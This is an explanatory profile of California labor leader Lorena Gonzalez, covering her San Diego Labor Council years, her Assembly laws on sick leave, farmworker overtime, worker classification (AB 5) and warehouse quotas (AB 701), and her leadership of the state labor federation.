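# Lorena Gonzalez: from San Diego labor leader and California assemblymember to head of the state's labor federation

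## Who is Lorena Gonzalez, and how did she come to lead San Diego's unions?

Lorena Gonzalez has been president of the California Federation of Labor Unions since July 2022. The federation is a statewide alliance of more than 1,300 unions with 2.3 million members, according to its *About Us* page. From May 2013 to January 2022, she was a Democratic member of the California State Assembly, the lower house of the state legislature. For the five years before that, she ran the San Diego-Imperial Counties Labor Council (the Labor Council), an alliance of local unions in the two counties on the Mexican border. She was the first woman and the first person of color to lead either organization, according to America's Work Force Union Podcast's *Lorena Gonzalez on California Labor, Women in Trades and Worker Power*.

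### How unions and bills work in California

Most union members belong to a local union, which deals with their employer. A local can also join a central labor council for its area and a federation for its state. The AFL-CIO, the largest national federation of US labor unions, charters both. Joining is voluntary, according to the postal workers' union APWU in *AFL-CIO Affiliation*. Councils endorse candidates for local office and recommend candidates for the state legislature, while the state federation endorses candidates for state and federal office and promotes legislation. Member unions handle their own contracts, so the head of a council or federation works mainly through money, volunteers and persuasion.

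Much of that persuasion concerns bills. In California, the legislator who introduces a bill is its author, and the sponsor is usually an outside group that proposed the bill and campaigns for it. (In Congress, "sponsor" means the legislator.) Micheli (2024), in *Frequently Asked Questions about Sponsored Bills*, reports a standing complaint that legislators and their staff do not fully understand the bills sponsors bring them.

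A bill goes first to a policy committee and then, if it would cost the state money, to an appropriations committee. In the Assembly, a bill that would cost $150,000 or more generally goes on the suspense file, a list of bills whose fate the committee announces in rapid hearings twice a year, typically without giving reasons, according to the California Budget & Policy Center's *How California Policies Are Made*. Bills that advance need 41 of 80 votes on the Assembly floor and then go through the same process in the Senate. The governor normally has 12 days to sign a bill, veto it or let it become law unsigned, according to the California State Capitol Museum's *Life Cycle of a Bill*. Two thirds of each house can override a veto, but this almost never happens, so a governor can block a union's bill even when the union has a comfortable majority in both houses.

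### Early career

Gonzalez grew up in Oceanside and Vista, in northern San Diego County. Her father had come from Mexico as a teenager to work in the strawberry fields, and her mother worked as a nurse at Tri-City Medical Center for 40 years. Voice of San Diego (2008), a local nonprofit news site, reported that her mother took part in three failed attempts to unionize the nurses there. Gonzalez's best friend was the daughter of Jerry Butkiewicz, a postal clerk who later led the Labor Council. One summer Gonzalez worked with him at the council's community services arm, packing food for striking workers.

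Gonzalez earned a bachelor's degree in American studies at Stanford in 1993, a master's in American government at Georgetown in 1995 and a law degree at UCLA in 1999, according to The Stanford Daily's *Lorena Gonzalez ’93* (2020). She then joined the office of Cruz Bustamante, California's lieutenant governor, on a fellowship. Her brother Marco, an environmental lawyer, urged her to start with environmental policy, and her work included opposing offshore drilling. Bustamante soon promoted her to policy director, and she later advised him from his Los Angeles and San Diego offices, where she also began working on labor issues. She told America's Work Force Union Podcast that the job taught her how agencies and laws meant for the coast and state land could also protect workers on job sites, a lesson she drew on repeatedly in San Diego.

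In 2005 she ran for the San Diego City Council in a special election for District 2. She lost the January 2006 runoff to Kevin Faulconer, a Republican, by 724 votes out of 29,448. Her supporters pointed to Faulconer's larger budget, his longer campaign and the low turnout of a January vote. Gonzalez told Voice of San Diego that the local Democratic Party's weak organization had also contributed. Years later she told The Stanford Daily, "I wasn't that into it." She was interested in state policy, and council candidates spend a lot of time on stop signs and speed bumps.

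The San Diego Ethics Commission reported in *Ethics Commission Announces Settlement with Former City Candidate Lorena Gonzalez* (2009) that Gonzalez's campaign committee had failed to disclose $4,377.87 in payments to four vendors. The commission set a $500 fine and counted further accounting errors as an aggravating factor. It also concluded that Gonzalez had reasonably relied on her professional treasurer, Xavier Martinez, who accepted responsibility and agreed to pay the fine.

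### Taking over the Labor Council

The Labor Council hired her as political director in September 2006. Mickey Kasparian, president of the local United Food and Commercial Workers, had urged her to take the job because he wanted a stronger political department. She was an obvious fit because she had been a candidate and had spent years in a statewide office.

Gonzalez describes the work in *The Scott Peters I Know*, a warm but specific endorsement of Peters for Congress. Her first task was to get a ban on Wal-Mart supercenters onto the city council's agenda. Labor had backed Peters's opponent and assumed that Peters, then council president, wouldn't help. Gonzalez knew him from environmental issues and asked him directly over breakfast, and he agreed. She went back to him for a broader living-wage ordinance with stronger enforcement.

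Butkiewicz announced on October 18, 2007 that he would leave at the end of the year, and he recommended Gonzalez as his successor. Sources differ on when she took over. Voice of San Diego and The Stanford Daily give 2007, while East County Magazine's *Labor Council Leader Lorena Gonzalez to Speak May 2 in La Mesa* (2012) gives January 2008. The planned two-step handover explains most of the difference. According to Voice of San Diego's *Butkiewicz, Who Turned Local Labor Into a Vital Force, to Step Down* (2007), the council's board was to appoint an interim leader when he left, and an election would follow in the spring. So the unions chose her around the end of 2007, she was in charge from January 2008, and in late March delegates from the 119 member unions elected her to a full four-year term. The vote was unanimous and she ran unopposed, according to a news report reprinted in the blog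 post *I think Lorena Gonzalez might be my new best friend* (2010).

Butkiewicz left her an organization with unusually good relations with local business, but the mayor and the city attorney blamed union influence for the deals behind a $1 billion shortfall in the city's pension fund. Voice of San Diego wrote that by choosing Gonzalez, the unions signaled that politics and government were their central focus. The reasoning was that unions can try to elect people who will write into law what workers cannot win by striking.

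### Elections, permits and "greenmail"

The first test came in November 2008. The Labor Council recruited candidates, endorsed early and paid for campaigns, and its choices won three San Diego council seats, two in neighboring Chula Vista and one in the Assembly. Tom Shepard, a Republican consultant, praised the council's recruiting and its nerve in committing so early. Duane Dichiara, another Republican consultant, who had run two of the losing campaigns, told Voice of San Diego that Barack Obama's lopsided local vote had carried labor's candidates, and that Gonzalez should not be "born on third and think you hit a triple". Both men can be right, because Obama's popularity helped Democrats in general but does not explain why labor's preferred Democrats were the ones on the ballot.

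Stephen Whitburn lost the labor endorsement, and then the council race, to a fellow Democrat, Todd Gloria. Whitburn's campaign manager said the unions had dropped him because he would not back their choice for council president. Gonzalez called the charge false, and wrote in a letter to Voice of San Diego that Whitburn was the one who had promised to vote with labor every time. Gonzalez's brother, who had endorsed Whitburn, publicly sided with the campaign manager. A month after the election, the new council chose labor's candidate, Ben Hueso, as its president by six votes to two.

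Gonzalez next turned to the San Diego County Board of Supervisors, where five Republicans had held all five seats since 1995. The Labor Council backed a measure to limit supervisors to two four-year terms. In *Should County Supervisors Have Term Limits?*, a debate on the public broadcaster KPBS, Gonzalez argued that incumbents were nearly impossible to beat because districts were the size of a congressional seat and contributions were capped at $500. She added that each supervisor had spent about $20 million on discretionary grants that kept them popular. Her opponent, the lobbyist John Dadian, called term limits anti-democratic and asked what bigger special interest there was than the labor unions paying for the measure. He had a point about consistency, since labor had fought term limits for state legislators and members of Congress. Gonzalez replied that term limits already applied to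 other offices, from the city council to the presidency, and had made the state's representatives more diverse. In an earlier email interview with Voice of San Diego, she had argued instead that state lawmaking was complex enough to reward experience in a way that county government was not. That argument also suited labor's interests, because the movement had many allies in Sacramento but none on the county board.

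Voters approved the measure in June 2010 with 68.9 percent of the vote, as East County Magazine's *Term Limits for Supervisors Passes* (2010) reported. The measure did not count terms already served, so it removed no supervisors immediately.

Unions turned election results into jobs through public construction. Gonzalez wanted local workers on projects built with tax money or on public land, and unions pursued this through project labor agreements, in which a builder accepts union terms for a whole project in exchange for a guaranteed supply of labor. In May 2009 the San Diego Unified school board voted 3-2 to require one on larger projects under its new construction bond. Supporters say such agreements let union and nonunion firms bid on equal terms. Critics told Voice of San Diego that the rules deterred nonunion firms from bidding. A contractors' article, *ABC Will Tackle Challenge*, attributed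 the vote to the three union-backed board members and the 2008 elections, which broadly fits the Labor Council's strategy.

The harsher accusation concerned environmental law. The political scientist Steve Erie observed in 2008 that labor in San Diego was weak compared with labor in Los Angeles and needed partners. Environmental groups were natural partners, and Gonzalez had a family connection to them. When Westfield feared a lawsuit over a mall expansion that she supported, it asked her to arrange a meeting with Friends of Rose Canyon, which her brother represented. The two sides reached a confidential settlement. Eric Christen, who directed a contractors' coalition that fights union agreements, considered this sort of alliance a racket. He said environmental objections "melt away" once a developer signs with the unions, a practice his side called "greenmail".

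The siblings' record only partly fits the charge. Marco Gonzalez filed three lawsuits against a desalination plant in Carlsbad that his sister publicly supported. The $520 million expansion of the San Diego Convention Center fits the charge much better. Unions sued over the project's environmental assessment and financing, then dropped the suits in November 2012 after winning commitments on local hiring, worker protections and benefits. CalWatchdog's *Greenmail lives in San Diego, making PLA ban irrelevant* (2012) took this as proof of the charge.

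Voters had barred the city that June from requiring project labor agreements. The San Diego Reader reported that the unions considered their pact legal because they had signed it with the construction company, not the city. The California Policy Center's *Finally Got It! Secret Union Deal for San Diego Convention Center* objected to the lack of any public hearing or vote. The deal shows that the unions were willing to drop an environmental case in exchange for labor terms. Because they withdrew the case, no judge had to decide whether it had merit.

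### The 2012 elections and her departure

That June had gone badly for labor. Besides the ban on required labor agreements, voters approved an overhaul of city pensions with 65.81 percent of the vote (City of San Diego, 2012). Labor did better in November. Bob Filner, a Democratic congressman, beat Carl DeMaio, a Republican councilman and fierce critic of the unions, in the mayor's race, and Democrats took a 5-4 majority on the city council. In *San Diego Progressives Have a Lot to Be Thankful For*, Gonzalez (2012) also listed among the year's wins Peters's election to Congress, the election of the first Democratic county supervisor in two decades, and the defeat of Proposition 32, a state measure that would have severely restricted union political funding.

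A committee sponsored by the Labor Council spent $244,038 against DeMaio, nearly all of it before October, according to City of San Diego figures. Republicans credited Gonzalez with his defeat, Voice of San Diego (2012) reported, while she and her staff pointed to a loose network of activists and union members whom DeMaio and Proposition 32 had angered. Another Voice of San Diego analysis also attributed his defeat to a backlash against his hostility to labor, as well as a more liberal electorate.

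By then Gonzalez was talking less about campaigns and more about organizing, which for her did not always mean signing up union members. Her favorite example was the United Taxi Workers of San Diego, which drivers had formed that July. Because the law treated the drivers as self-employed independent contractors, they had no right to bargain collectively, but they could campaign through the Labor Council for changes in city policy. The council had grown from about 120,000 working families in 2008 to more than 192,000, and the teachers' union was among the new members.

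Filner's victory also led to an open Assembly seat. Juan Vargas took Filner's seat in Congress, Hueso took Vargas's seat in the state Senate, and Gonzalez won Hueso's Assembly seat on May 21, 2013. She resigned from the Labor Council the next day, and that evening its delegates elected Richard Barrera, whom she had recommended, to replace her. She told The Stanford Daily that she had grown tired of helping to elect people who gave the right answers about workers and then put workers last.

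After Filner left office that summer, Gonzalez endorsed Nathan Fletcher, a former Republican legislator, for mayor before the Labor Council had made its choice. Some of her former colleagues objected. In an *Open Letter to Lorena Gonzalez* in La Prensa San Diego, Jim Mahler, president of a college teachers' union, wrote that for years she had told member unions never to endorse a candidate before the council did, and that Fletcher had voted with labor 18 percent of the time. She had cited Fletcher's help in winning health benefits for janitors, but Mahler attributed that help to election-season calculation.

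Mahler's case about the early endorsement is strong, because he was holding Gonzalez to her own rule. He also alleged that she had encouraged Filner to run for mayor to set off the chain of vacancies that ended in her Assembly seat. The vacancies occurred in that sequence, but the motive is Mahler's inference. Voice of San Diego did call her interest in Hueso's seat a "pretty poorly kept secret".

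## What did she do in the Assembly, and how much power did she have there?

Gonzalez won the May 2013 special election outright with 71 percent of the vote. Steve Castaneda, a fellow Democrat and former Chula Vista councilmember, took 26 percent, and only about 25,000 people voted. The district, which covered southern San Diego, Chula Vista and National City, was safe for a Democrat. No opponent got more than 29 percent in her four re-elections, so she could challenge large employers with little risk of losing her seat.

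### The Appropriations chair

Anthony Rendon became speaker of the Assembly on March 7, 2016. Three days later he made Gonzalez chair of the Appropriations Committee, and she was the first Latina in the post, according to Times of San Diego. She held it until she left the Assembly on January 5, 2022.

The speaker chooses committee chairs, and Gonzalez had backed Rendon early in his campaign for speaker. Word & Brown's *Speaker Rendon Names New California Assembly Committee Chairs* called her chairmanship perhaps the most coveted "juice" post, meaning a place on a committee that attracts campaign money because its bills affect rich or well-connected industries. Two of Rendon's rivals for speaker lost leadership or committee posts in the same reshuffle. Rendon had also spoken of giving committee chairs more authority, which made the appointment more valuable than it would have been under his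 predecessors.

The chair's power comes mostly from the suspense file. The committee hears a costly bill at a public meeting and normally places it on the file without deciding on it. The chair then goes through the list privately with staff and the Assembly's leaders before the committee announces the results at a later hearing. A bill can pass, pass with amendments or stay in the committee, and a bill that stays there usually goes no further that year. An author who dislikes the amendments has little choice but to accept them, because refusing would mean losing the bill.

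Defenders of the procedure say it lets legislators compare the cost of hundreds of bills at once. Critics object that it lets legislators kill a popular bill without voting against it on the record or explaining why. These claims can both be true, but the need to compare costs doesn't explain why legislators give no reasons for killing a bill.

Democrats held 12 of the committee's 17 seats in 2017, according to Ballotpedia's *Appropriations Committee, California State Assembly*, so Gonzalez did not need Republican votes. Senate bills with a cost to the state also went through her committee, as did her own bills. But her authority came from the speaker, who could take it back. As chair, she also had no power over the Senate's own appropriations committee, the governor or the voters, and voters would later undo part of her most famous law.

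### Paid sick leave and farmworker overtime

Gonzalez passed her first major labor law, AB 1522, before she became chair. She introduced it in January 2014, eight months after her election, and Governor Jerry Brown signed it that September. It gave paid sick leave to about 6.5 million Californians, many of them part-time or temporary workers who had none. Employees earn at least one hour of leave for every 30 hours worked, and the original law let employers cap its use at 24 hours, or three days, a year. It applied to anyone who worked at least 30 days in a year for the same employer, with no exemption for small firms.

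The California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups opposed it, largely because of the cost to those small firms. Gonzalez also had to accept a final version that left out home-care workers paid through the state's In-Home Supportive Services program, whose leave would have cost the state money. Those workers did not get coverage until 2018. The Legislature later raised the annual minimum for most workers to 40 hours, or five days, starting in 2024.

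Farmworker overtime was harder to pass. Federal law exempts farmworkers from overtime pay, and California required it only after ten hours in a day or 60 in a week. Most other workers in the state got it after eight hours in a day or 40 in a week. Gonzalez's first bill to close the gap failed on the Assembly floor in June 2016, three votes short. She put the proposal into another bill, AB 1066, which passed the Assembly 44-32 that August, and Brown signed it in September. The law required employers with more than 25 workers to lower their thresholds each year from 2019, reaching eight and 40 hours in 2022. Smaller farms had until 2025.

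Growers argued that the work is seasonal, that they compete with farms in states without such rules, and that they would cut hours rather than pay time and a half. Supporters, led by the United Farm Workers union, replied that the exemption had no justification beyond history. One example of what was at stake for both sides is the weekly pay of a worker on a large farm who earns $15 an hour and works six ten-hour days.

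| | Hours at $15 | Hours at $22.50 | Week's pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rule, 60 hours | 60 | 0 | $900 |
| New rule, 60 hours | 40 | 20 | $1,050 |
| New rule, grower cuts the week to 40 hours | 40 | 0 | $600 |

The worker gains $150 if the hours stay the same and loses $300 if the grower stops at 40. Anyone working less than a little over 53 hours takes home less than before, although for less work. So the law's effect on income depends on how much growers cut hours, and their warning about shorter weeks was a serious objection even for someone who cared only about farmworkers.

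### AB 5 and the fight over independent contractors

Laws on minimum wages, overtime and paid sick leave protect employees, but generally not independent contractors such as San Diego's taxi drivers. AB 5, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2019, dealt with who counts as an employee.

Gonzalez did not invent the test in the bill. The California Supreme Court had adopted it in 2018 in *Dynamex*, a case about delivery drivers, for claims under the state's wage orders, which set basic pay and hours rules by industry. AB 5 wrote the test into statute and extended it to the rest of the Labor Code and to unemployment insurance. It starts from the assumption that a worker is an employee. To treat someone as a contractor, a company has to prove all of the following:

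- A: the worker is free from the company's control and direction, both in the contract and in practice.
- B: the work is outside the usual course of the company's business.
- C: the worker customarily runs an independent trade or business of the same kind.

The California Labor and Workforce Development Agency's *Frequently Asked Questions on AB 5* illustrates part B with examples from the court's opinion. A shop that calls in a plumber to fix a leak passes because plumbing isn't its business, but a bakery that regularly hires cake decorators fails. Part C requires that the worker already have a business, not just that they could start one. Under the older *Borello* test, courts weigh about a dozen factors, none of them decisive, whereas under AB 5 failing any one part makes the worker an employee. That makes the outcome easier to predict, but it also classifies as employees some people who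 really do work for themselves.

Freelancers made that complaint loudly. A magazine's usual business is publishing articles, so a freelance writer fails part B however independent she is. As first passed, AB 5 let writers and photographers remain contractors only if they made no more than 35 submissions a year to each client. Some publishers dropped Californians instead of hiring them. In December 2019, Vox Media ended its arrangements with about 200 freelancers at its sports site SB Nation. Gonzalez responded with a second bill, the California Legislature's *AB 2257* (2020), which Newsom signed a year after the first. It removed the cap and widened the exemptions for writers, photographers, musicians and others.

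The long list of exemptions now includes doctors, lawyers, architects, insurance agents, commercial fishers and competition judges, some only under further conditions. *Borello* still applies to most exempt workers, so an exemption does not automatically make anyone a contractor. The freelancers had a good case, and the speed of the revision is evidence for it. The length of the list also weakens the main argument for the test, which was that it was simple.

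Truckers had a similar problem with part B. An owner-operator who hauls freight for a trucking company does the same work as the company. The California Trucking Association argued in court that federal law on motor carriers overrode AB 5 and won an injunction that kept the state law from applying to trucking for more than two years. A federal appeals court ruled against the association in 2021, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2022.

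The app companies had the most money to spend. Uber, Lyft and DoorDash said drivers valued the freedom to choose their hours and would lose it as employees. Uber said it would have to drop 80 percent of its drivers nationwide. AB 5 did not prohibit flexible schedules, but the companies' warning was plausible because a company that pays by the hour has a reason to limit how many people log on when business is slow.

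Uber and Lyft kept treating drivers as contractors after AB 5 took effect in January 2020. In August a court ordered them to comply, and they threatened to shut down in California before winning a delay. The companies had also put their own measure, Proposition 22, on the November ballot. They spent more than $205 million on it, while opponents spent about $19 million, mostly from unions. It passed with 58.6 percent of the vote.

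Proposition 22 makes app-based drivers contractors as long as the company does not set their hours, require them to accept particular jobs, stop them from working for competitors or bar them from other work. In return, drivers get some benefits that ordinary contractors lack, including a guarantee of 120 percent of the local minimum wage, 30 cents a mile for expenses and, for those who drive enough, money toward health insurance. The wage guarantee covers only the time from accepting a job to finishing it, so waiting between jobs is unpaid.

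A union and several drivers challenged Proposition 22, and in August 2021 a trial judge, Frank Roesch, declared all of it invalid. An appeals court reversed most of that decision in 2023. According to JD Supra, it struck only provisions on which future laws would count as amendments. Amending Proposition 22 required a seven-eighths vote of the Legislature, and one of those provisions had put collective bargaining under that rule. In July 2024 the California Supreme Court unanimously upheld the measure's classification of drivers. It held that the state constitution lets voters, as well as the Legislature, make laws on workers' compensation, the insurance for injuries on the job. Horvitz & Levy's *Supreme Court rejects a challenge to Prop. 22, defers judgment on another* (2024) explains that the justices left for later a second question, about the measure's limits on what the Legislature could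 still do for drivers.

Labor then tried a different approach. A 2025 bill by Assemblymember Buffy Wicks left drivers as contractors but gave them the right to bargain collectively, supervised by a state board (California Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement, *Transportation network company drivers*, 2025). Newsom signed it that October.

On October 1, 2026, the state announced that Lyft would pay $272.5 million to settle allegations that it had misclassified drivers between April 2016 and December 2020, when Proposition 22 took effect. Drivers will receive 87 percent of the money, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations, which calls the settlement the largest wage-and-hour settlement in California's history (*California Labor Commissioner's Office announces record-setting $272.5 million settlement with Lyft*). AB 5 can account for only part of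 the settlement, since most of that period came before the law and the *Dynamex* ruling already covered some of the claims.

### Warehouse quotas

AB 701 was her last major labor law and the one closest to her later work on technology. It dealt with a form of algorithmic management, the use of software to set, track, judge or discipline people's work. The best-known example was in Amazon's warehouses, where the company's systems recorded how fast each worker handled items and how much "time off task" each had. Amazon said it monitored that time to find problems with workers' tools. Critics told KQED that the monitoring pushed people to skip breaks and put off going to the bathroom (*Newsom Signs First-in-Nation Law Protecting California Workers in Retail Warehouses, Like Amazon's*, 2021).

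Gonzalez said of the bill to regulate warehouse productivity quotas, "We're absolutely targeting the practices of Amazon", and added that other retailers were picking them up (Symon, 2021, *Bill To Regulate Warehouse Worker Productivity Quotas Passes Senate 26-11*). The bill's sponsors were the Teamsters, the Los Angeles County Federation of Labor and the Warehouse Worker Resource Center, a nonprofit.

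The law covers employers with at least 100 workers at one warehouse or 1,000 across their warehouses in the state, and workers from staffing agencies can count toward the total. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 701* (2021) defines a quota as a required speed, number of tasks or amount of material within a set time, which workers may be disciplined for missing. Employers must give each worker a written description of every quota and the possible penalties for missing it. They may not impose a quota that prevents workers from taking meal and rest breaks, using the bathroom (including the walk there) or following safety rules. They also may not discipline anyone for missing such a quota or one they did not disclose. Time spent on safety counts as productive time, but breaks generally do not.

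Several provisions help workers enforce this. Someone who believes a quota made them miss a break or work unsafely can ask for the quota and 90 days of their own speed records, and the employer has 21 days to answer. If the employer punishes a worker within 90 days of the worker's first such request in a year, or of a complaint about quotas, the law presumes retaliation unless the employer can show another reason. Current and former workers can also ask a court to order the employer to comply, and can recover their legal fees if they win.

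Newsom's office said the law prohibits algorithms that disrupt breaks and safety, and Estes, in a law journal note, called it the first state legislation to protect workers from that kind of AI monitoring. Both descriptions slightly overstate what the law does. Its quota rules regulate the targets employers set and the punishment for missing them. They don't stop a company from tracking its workers or require human review before a firing. They also never mention algorithms and would apply equally to a supervisor with a stopwatch. One advantage of this is that an employer can't escape the law by arguing over what counts as AI.

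The argument for the bill was based on injury rates. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Warehouse distribution centers* (2021) cited an analysis of Amazon's records, supplied by Gonzalez, which found that its workers got hurt nearly twice as often as warehouse workers in general. The analysis came from a coalition critical of Amazon, and a comparison between companies can't isolate the effect of quotas. But news investigations had found a similar gap in serious injuries.

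Employers replied that they already paid for injuries through workers' compensation and so had good reason to prevent them. The committee's staff answered that Amazon's injury rate had reportedly risen by a third between 2016 and 2019 under those same incentives. Employers also said that their systems could not always separate time spent on safety from idle time, but this also supported the case for the bill. They had a stronger argument about lawsuits, because an early version would have let a worker renew the presumption of retaliation indefinitely by making a new request every 89 days. Gonzalez agreed to limit this to once a year, and offered to restrict court orders to suspending a bad quota and reversing the discipline that followed from it. The staff understood that, in exchange, the Chamber of Commerce would drop its "Job Killer" label but still oppose the bill.

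She also lost a larger provision, which would have required the state's workplace safety agency to write a standard on muscle and joint injuries in warehouses. It was in the July version of the bill but not in the final law. The Senate passed the bill 26-11, and the Assembly agreed to the changes 52-19. Rachel Michelin, president of the California Retailers Association, said the bill would worsen shortages and raise prices. Sheheryar Kaoosji, who ran the Warehouse Worker Resource Center, called it a modest compromise and told KQED there would "never be enough enforcement agents".

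The first year partly supported Kaoosji's worry. By December 2022 the state had received 168 reports of violations, more than half of them alleging quotas that conflicted with safety rules, according to the *AB 701 Legislative Report* from the California Labor Commissioner's Office. The office wrote to 1,105 warehouse employers, but only 361 replied. Investigators then visited 654 employers and issued 550 demands for documents. The effort was serious, but much of it went into finding out which employers had quotas.

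The largest known penalty came in 2024, when the labor commissioner cited Amazon for $5,901,700 over two warehouses in Moreno Valley and Redlands, east of Los Angeles. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Labor Commissioner Cites Amazon Nearly $6 Million for Violating California's Warehouse Quotas* (2024) lists 59,017 violations in less than five months, at $100 each. The violations affected nearly 3,000 workers, according to KQED's *California Fines Amazon Nearly $6 Million for Breaking Warehouse Worker Safety Rules*, so the penalty was about $2,000 per worker.

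Amazon appealed. "The truth is, we don't have fixed quotas", the company told Fortune (2024). It said it judged workers over a long period against the performance of the whole site. The commissioner argued that workers who face discipline for being slower than their colleagues do have a quota, even if it is hidden and keeps changing. Carrie Stone, who worked at Moreno Valley, told CalMatters (2024) that she was written up for missing her rate by 1 percent without knowing what the target was. Her account supports the commissioner's view, because missing a target by 1 percent implies that the target was a number. If ranking workers against each other falls outside the law's definition of a quota, any large warehouse could avoid the law by switching to that method.

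By then the state had cited four other employers, including Sysco and Dollar General, and the commissioner estimated that about 4,900 workers would receive quota notices as a result of its investigations. There is much less evidence about the law's effect on injuries. CalMatters found that in 2023, the law's second year, the two Amazon sites reported 6.3 and 8.9 serious injuries per 100 workers, compared with a state warehouse average of 4.8. Injury rates at those sites were still high, but the figures don't show what they would have been without the law. New York, Oregon and Washington soon adopted similar rules.

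## How did she come to lead the California Labor Federation, and what does the job involve?

Art Pulaski had led the California Labor Federation since 1996. In 2021, as he prepared to retire, several labor groups, including Gonzalez's old Labor Council, backed her to succeed him. On November 23, the federation's executive council recommended her in a nonbinding vote. A federation spokesman said Pulaski wanted to have the discussion about his successor before he retired (Symon, 2021, *California Labor Federation Votes To Recommend Assemblywoman Lorena Gonzalez As Next Leader*). Reporters who had seen the news in Politico pressed Gonzalez for an answer. "Stop texting me," she wrote on Twitter. "No one has offered me a job."

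Gonzalez announced her resignation from the Assembly on January 3, 2022, left her seat two days later and went to work for the federation while her predecessor, Pulaski, served out his last months. On July 27, at the federation's convention in San Francisco, she was sworn in as executive secretary-treasurer, its chief officer. She was the first person in the position who was not a white man.

The executive council can only recommend a leader. Officers are elected at a convention held every two years and open only to delegates from member unions in good standing, according to *California Labor Federation Biennial Convention*, by the statewide teachers' union CFT. Rank-and-file members therefore have no direct vote. In *Parlaying Organizing Efforts*, Neuman (2024), who attended the 2024 convention for a musicians' union, described the nomination of officers as one of its "pro forma" parts,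 so the council's recommendation was probably the decisive step in 2021.

### Why she left the Assembly

Gonzalez told the Assembly in her farewell speech that "no law is ever as powerful as a union contract", as Symon (2022) reported in *California Assemblywoman Lorena Gonzalez Resigns for Labor Union Post*. She made the same argument in an admiring Los Angeles Times column, *Lorena Gonzalez is a foul-mouthed Latina troublemaker*, and added that the Legislature's rules and norms had made her feel confined.

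Experience with her warehouse law partly supports the argument, because state investigators spent much of their first year finding out which employers had quotas, which a union inside the warehouse would have known. But only about 16 percent of California workers belonged to a union in 2020, so a sick leave law covers far more people than any contract can. Her reason also does not fully fit the new job, because the federation does not negotiate contracts and spends much of its effort on passing laws.

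She had political reasons as well. Governor Newsom had chosen Shirley Weber, another San Diego assemblymember, as secretary of state over Gonzalez, who had wanted the post for years. In late December 2021, new district lines put Gonzalez in the same district as Akilah Weber, a fellow Democrat and Shirley Weber's daughter. Symon also mentioned that Gonzalez was recovering from cancer and faced a potentially divisive primary.

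The executive council voted a month before new district lines put Gonzalez and Weber in the same district, so redistricting did not create the opening, though it made staying in the Assembly less attractive. Term limits mattered too, because even if Gonzalez had beaten Weber, she would have had to leave the Assembly within three years, whereas Pulaski had kept his job for 26. She told her colleagues that such a chance came up only "every few decades".

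The move had drawbacks for labor. A Capitol staffer told Symon that union people had been calling, worried that AB 5, her law on independent contractors, would lose its strongest defender in the Assembly. Unions would also lose her as chair of the Appropriations Committee. Tina Dominguez, a labor organizer, pointed out that state law would bar Gonzalez from contacting legislators directly for a year.

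### What the leader can and cannot do

Besides lobbying and endorsing candidates, the federation coordinates campaigns among its member unions. Democratic politicians value its endorsement because it brings money and thousands of union members who knock on doors and make phone calls. In April 2026 the federation withdrew its endorsement of Eric Swalwell, a congressman running for governor, a day after its president issued a statement on allegations against him. That August it endorsed Xavier Becerra for governor, along with candidates in more than 150 state and federal races.

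The leader shares these choices with convention delegates, who vote on the general-election endorsements. Member unions can also propose policies at the convention. In 2022 the delegates passed two resolutions from the CFT, one opposing new independent charter schools and the other supporting the PRO Act, a federal bill to make union organizing easier.

She has even less control over what the member unions do. They bargain their own contracts, take their own positions on bills and ballot measures, and can leave the federation. The United Farm Workers left in 2006 and stayed out for 16 years. Because the leader has few ways to compel anyone, temperament matters. The Los Angeles Times described Pulaski as a consensus builder who avoided publicity, and predicted that Gonzalez would be much louder and more combative. That could help with governors and employers, but it is less clearly an advantage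 with unions that disagree with each other.

### Organizing, a new title and a new name

At her first convention as leader, Gonzalez announced the return of the United Farm Workers and a statewide organizing drive called Unionize California. CFT reported that she promised to be "laser-focused on organizing workers". Delegates also heard from Chris Smalls, who had led the first successful union drive at an Amazon warehouse, and from Starbucks workers organizing their stores.

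Juan de la Torre, a former union organizer, argued in Symon (2022), *Former Assemblywoman Lorena Gonzalez Sworn In As Head of California Labor Federation*, that she cared more about raising union membership than about helping workers. He cited AB 5, which he said had hurt people who wanted contract work, and saw the farmworkers' return to the federation as a way for her to consolidate power. A larger federation does have more money and volunteers, but the farmworkers' union had its own reasons to work with her, since it had already led the campaign for her overtime law.

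By the July 2024 convention in San Diego, member unions had several successes to report. Neuman listed 1,700 workers organized at Disneyland by Actors' Equity, 20,000 student workers at California State University, and more than 5,000 new members since 2022 at a union of home-care workers. The federation's own count of members had grown from 2.1 million in 2022 to 2.3 million. It is hard to know how much of this is due to Unionize California, because individual unions ran those campaigns and a federation also grows when an existing union joins. Its most visible contribution was solidarity, as when hundreds of delegates left the convention to picket San Diego's airport with United Airlines flight attendants.

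The same convention elected Gonzalez with the title of president instead of executive secretary-treasurer. Delegates unanimously chose Jeff Freitas, president of the CFT, for the new second-ranking post of secretary-treasurer, the CFT told its members.

The federation's name changed around the same time. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, called the July 2024 gathering the convention of the California Federation of Labor Unions, while the CFT still used the old name. Gonzalez remained president after the next convention, in the summer of 2026, where the main dispute was over a tax on billionaires.

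### Proposition 40

Proposition 40, a measure on the November 2026 ballot, would have imposed a one-time 5 percent tax on the net worth of billionaires who lived in California on January 1, 2026. Someone with $2 billion in taxable wealth would have owed $100 million. The state had about 200 billionaires. Ninety percent of the money would have gone to health care and the rest to education and food assistance, according to the Hoover Institution's *CA Decides*.

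The measure came from SEIU-United Healthcare Workers West, a union of 120,000 hospital and other health care workers led by Dave Regan. While it was still heading for the ballot, Gonzalez told LAist that the federation would not consider an endorsement until July. In 2013 she had angered former colleagues by endorsing a candidate for mayor before the Labor Council did, but this time the delegates voted first, and more than two thirds of them supported the tax. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) announced the result and quoted her as saying that labor had "no sympathy for the billionaire tears".

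She was more measured in KQED's *Lorena Gonzalez on AI, Billionaires and the Future of Work* (2026), an interview that August. She would have preferred to keep the measure off the ballot, and she had talked to Newsom's chief of staff early on. She thought the governor could have avoided the fight by engaging seriously with how to pay for health care.

She began her case for the tax with federal cuts to Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes, which California calls Medi-Cal. She said the cuts put about 150,000 jobs and dozens of hospitals at risk, and that people with insurance would pay for those who lost it. The same federal law had cut taxes for billionaires, so she thought it fair to tax them to keep the hospitals open. Marisa Lagos, who interviewed her, asked why labor should use so much of its political influence on a one-time tax when the cuts were permanent. Gonzalez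 replied that a "bandaid" made sense because a new president could restore the funding in a couple of years.

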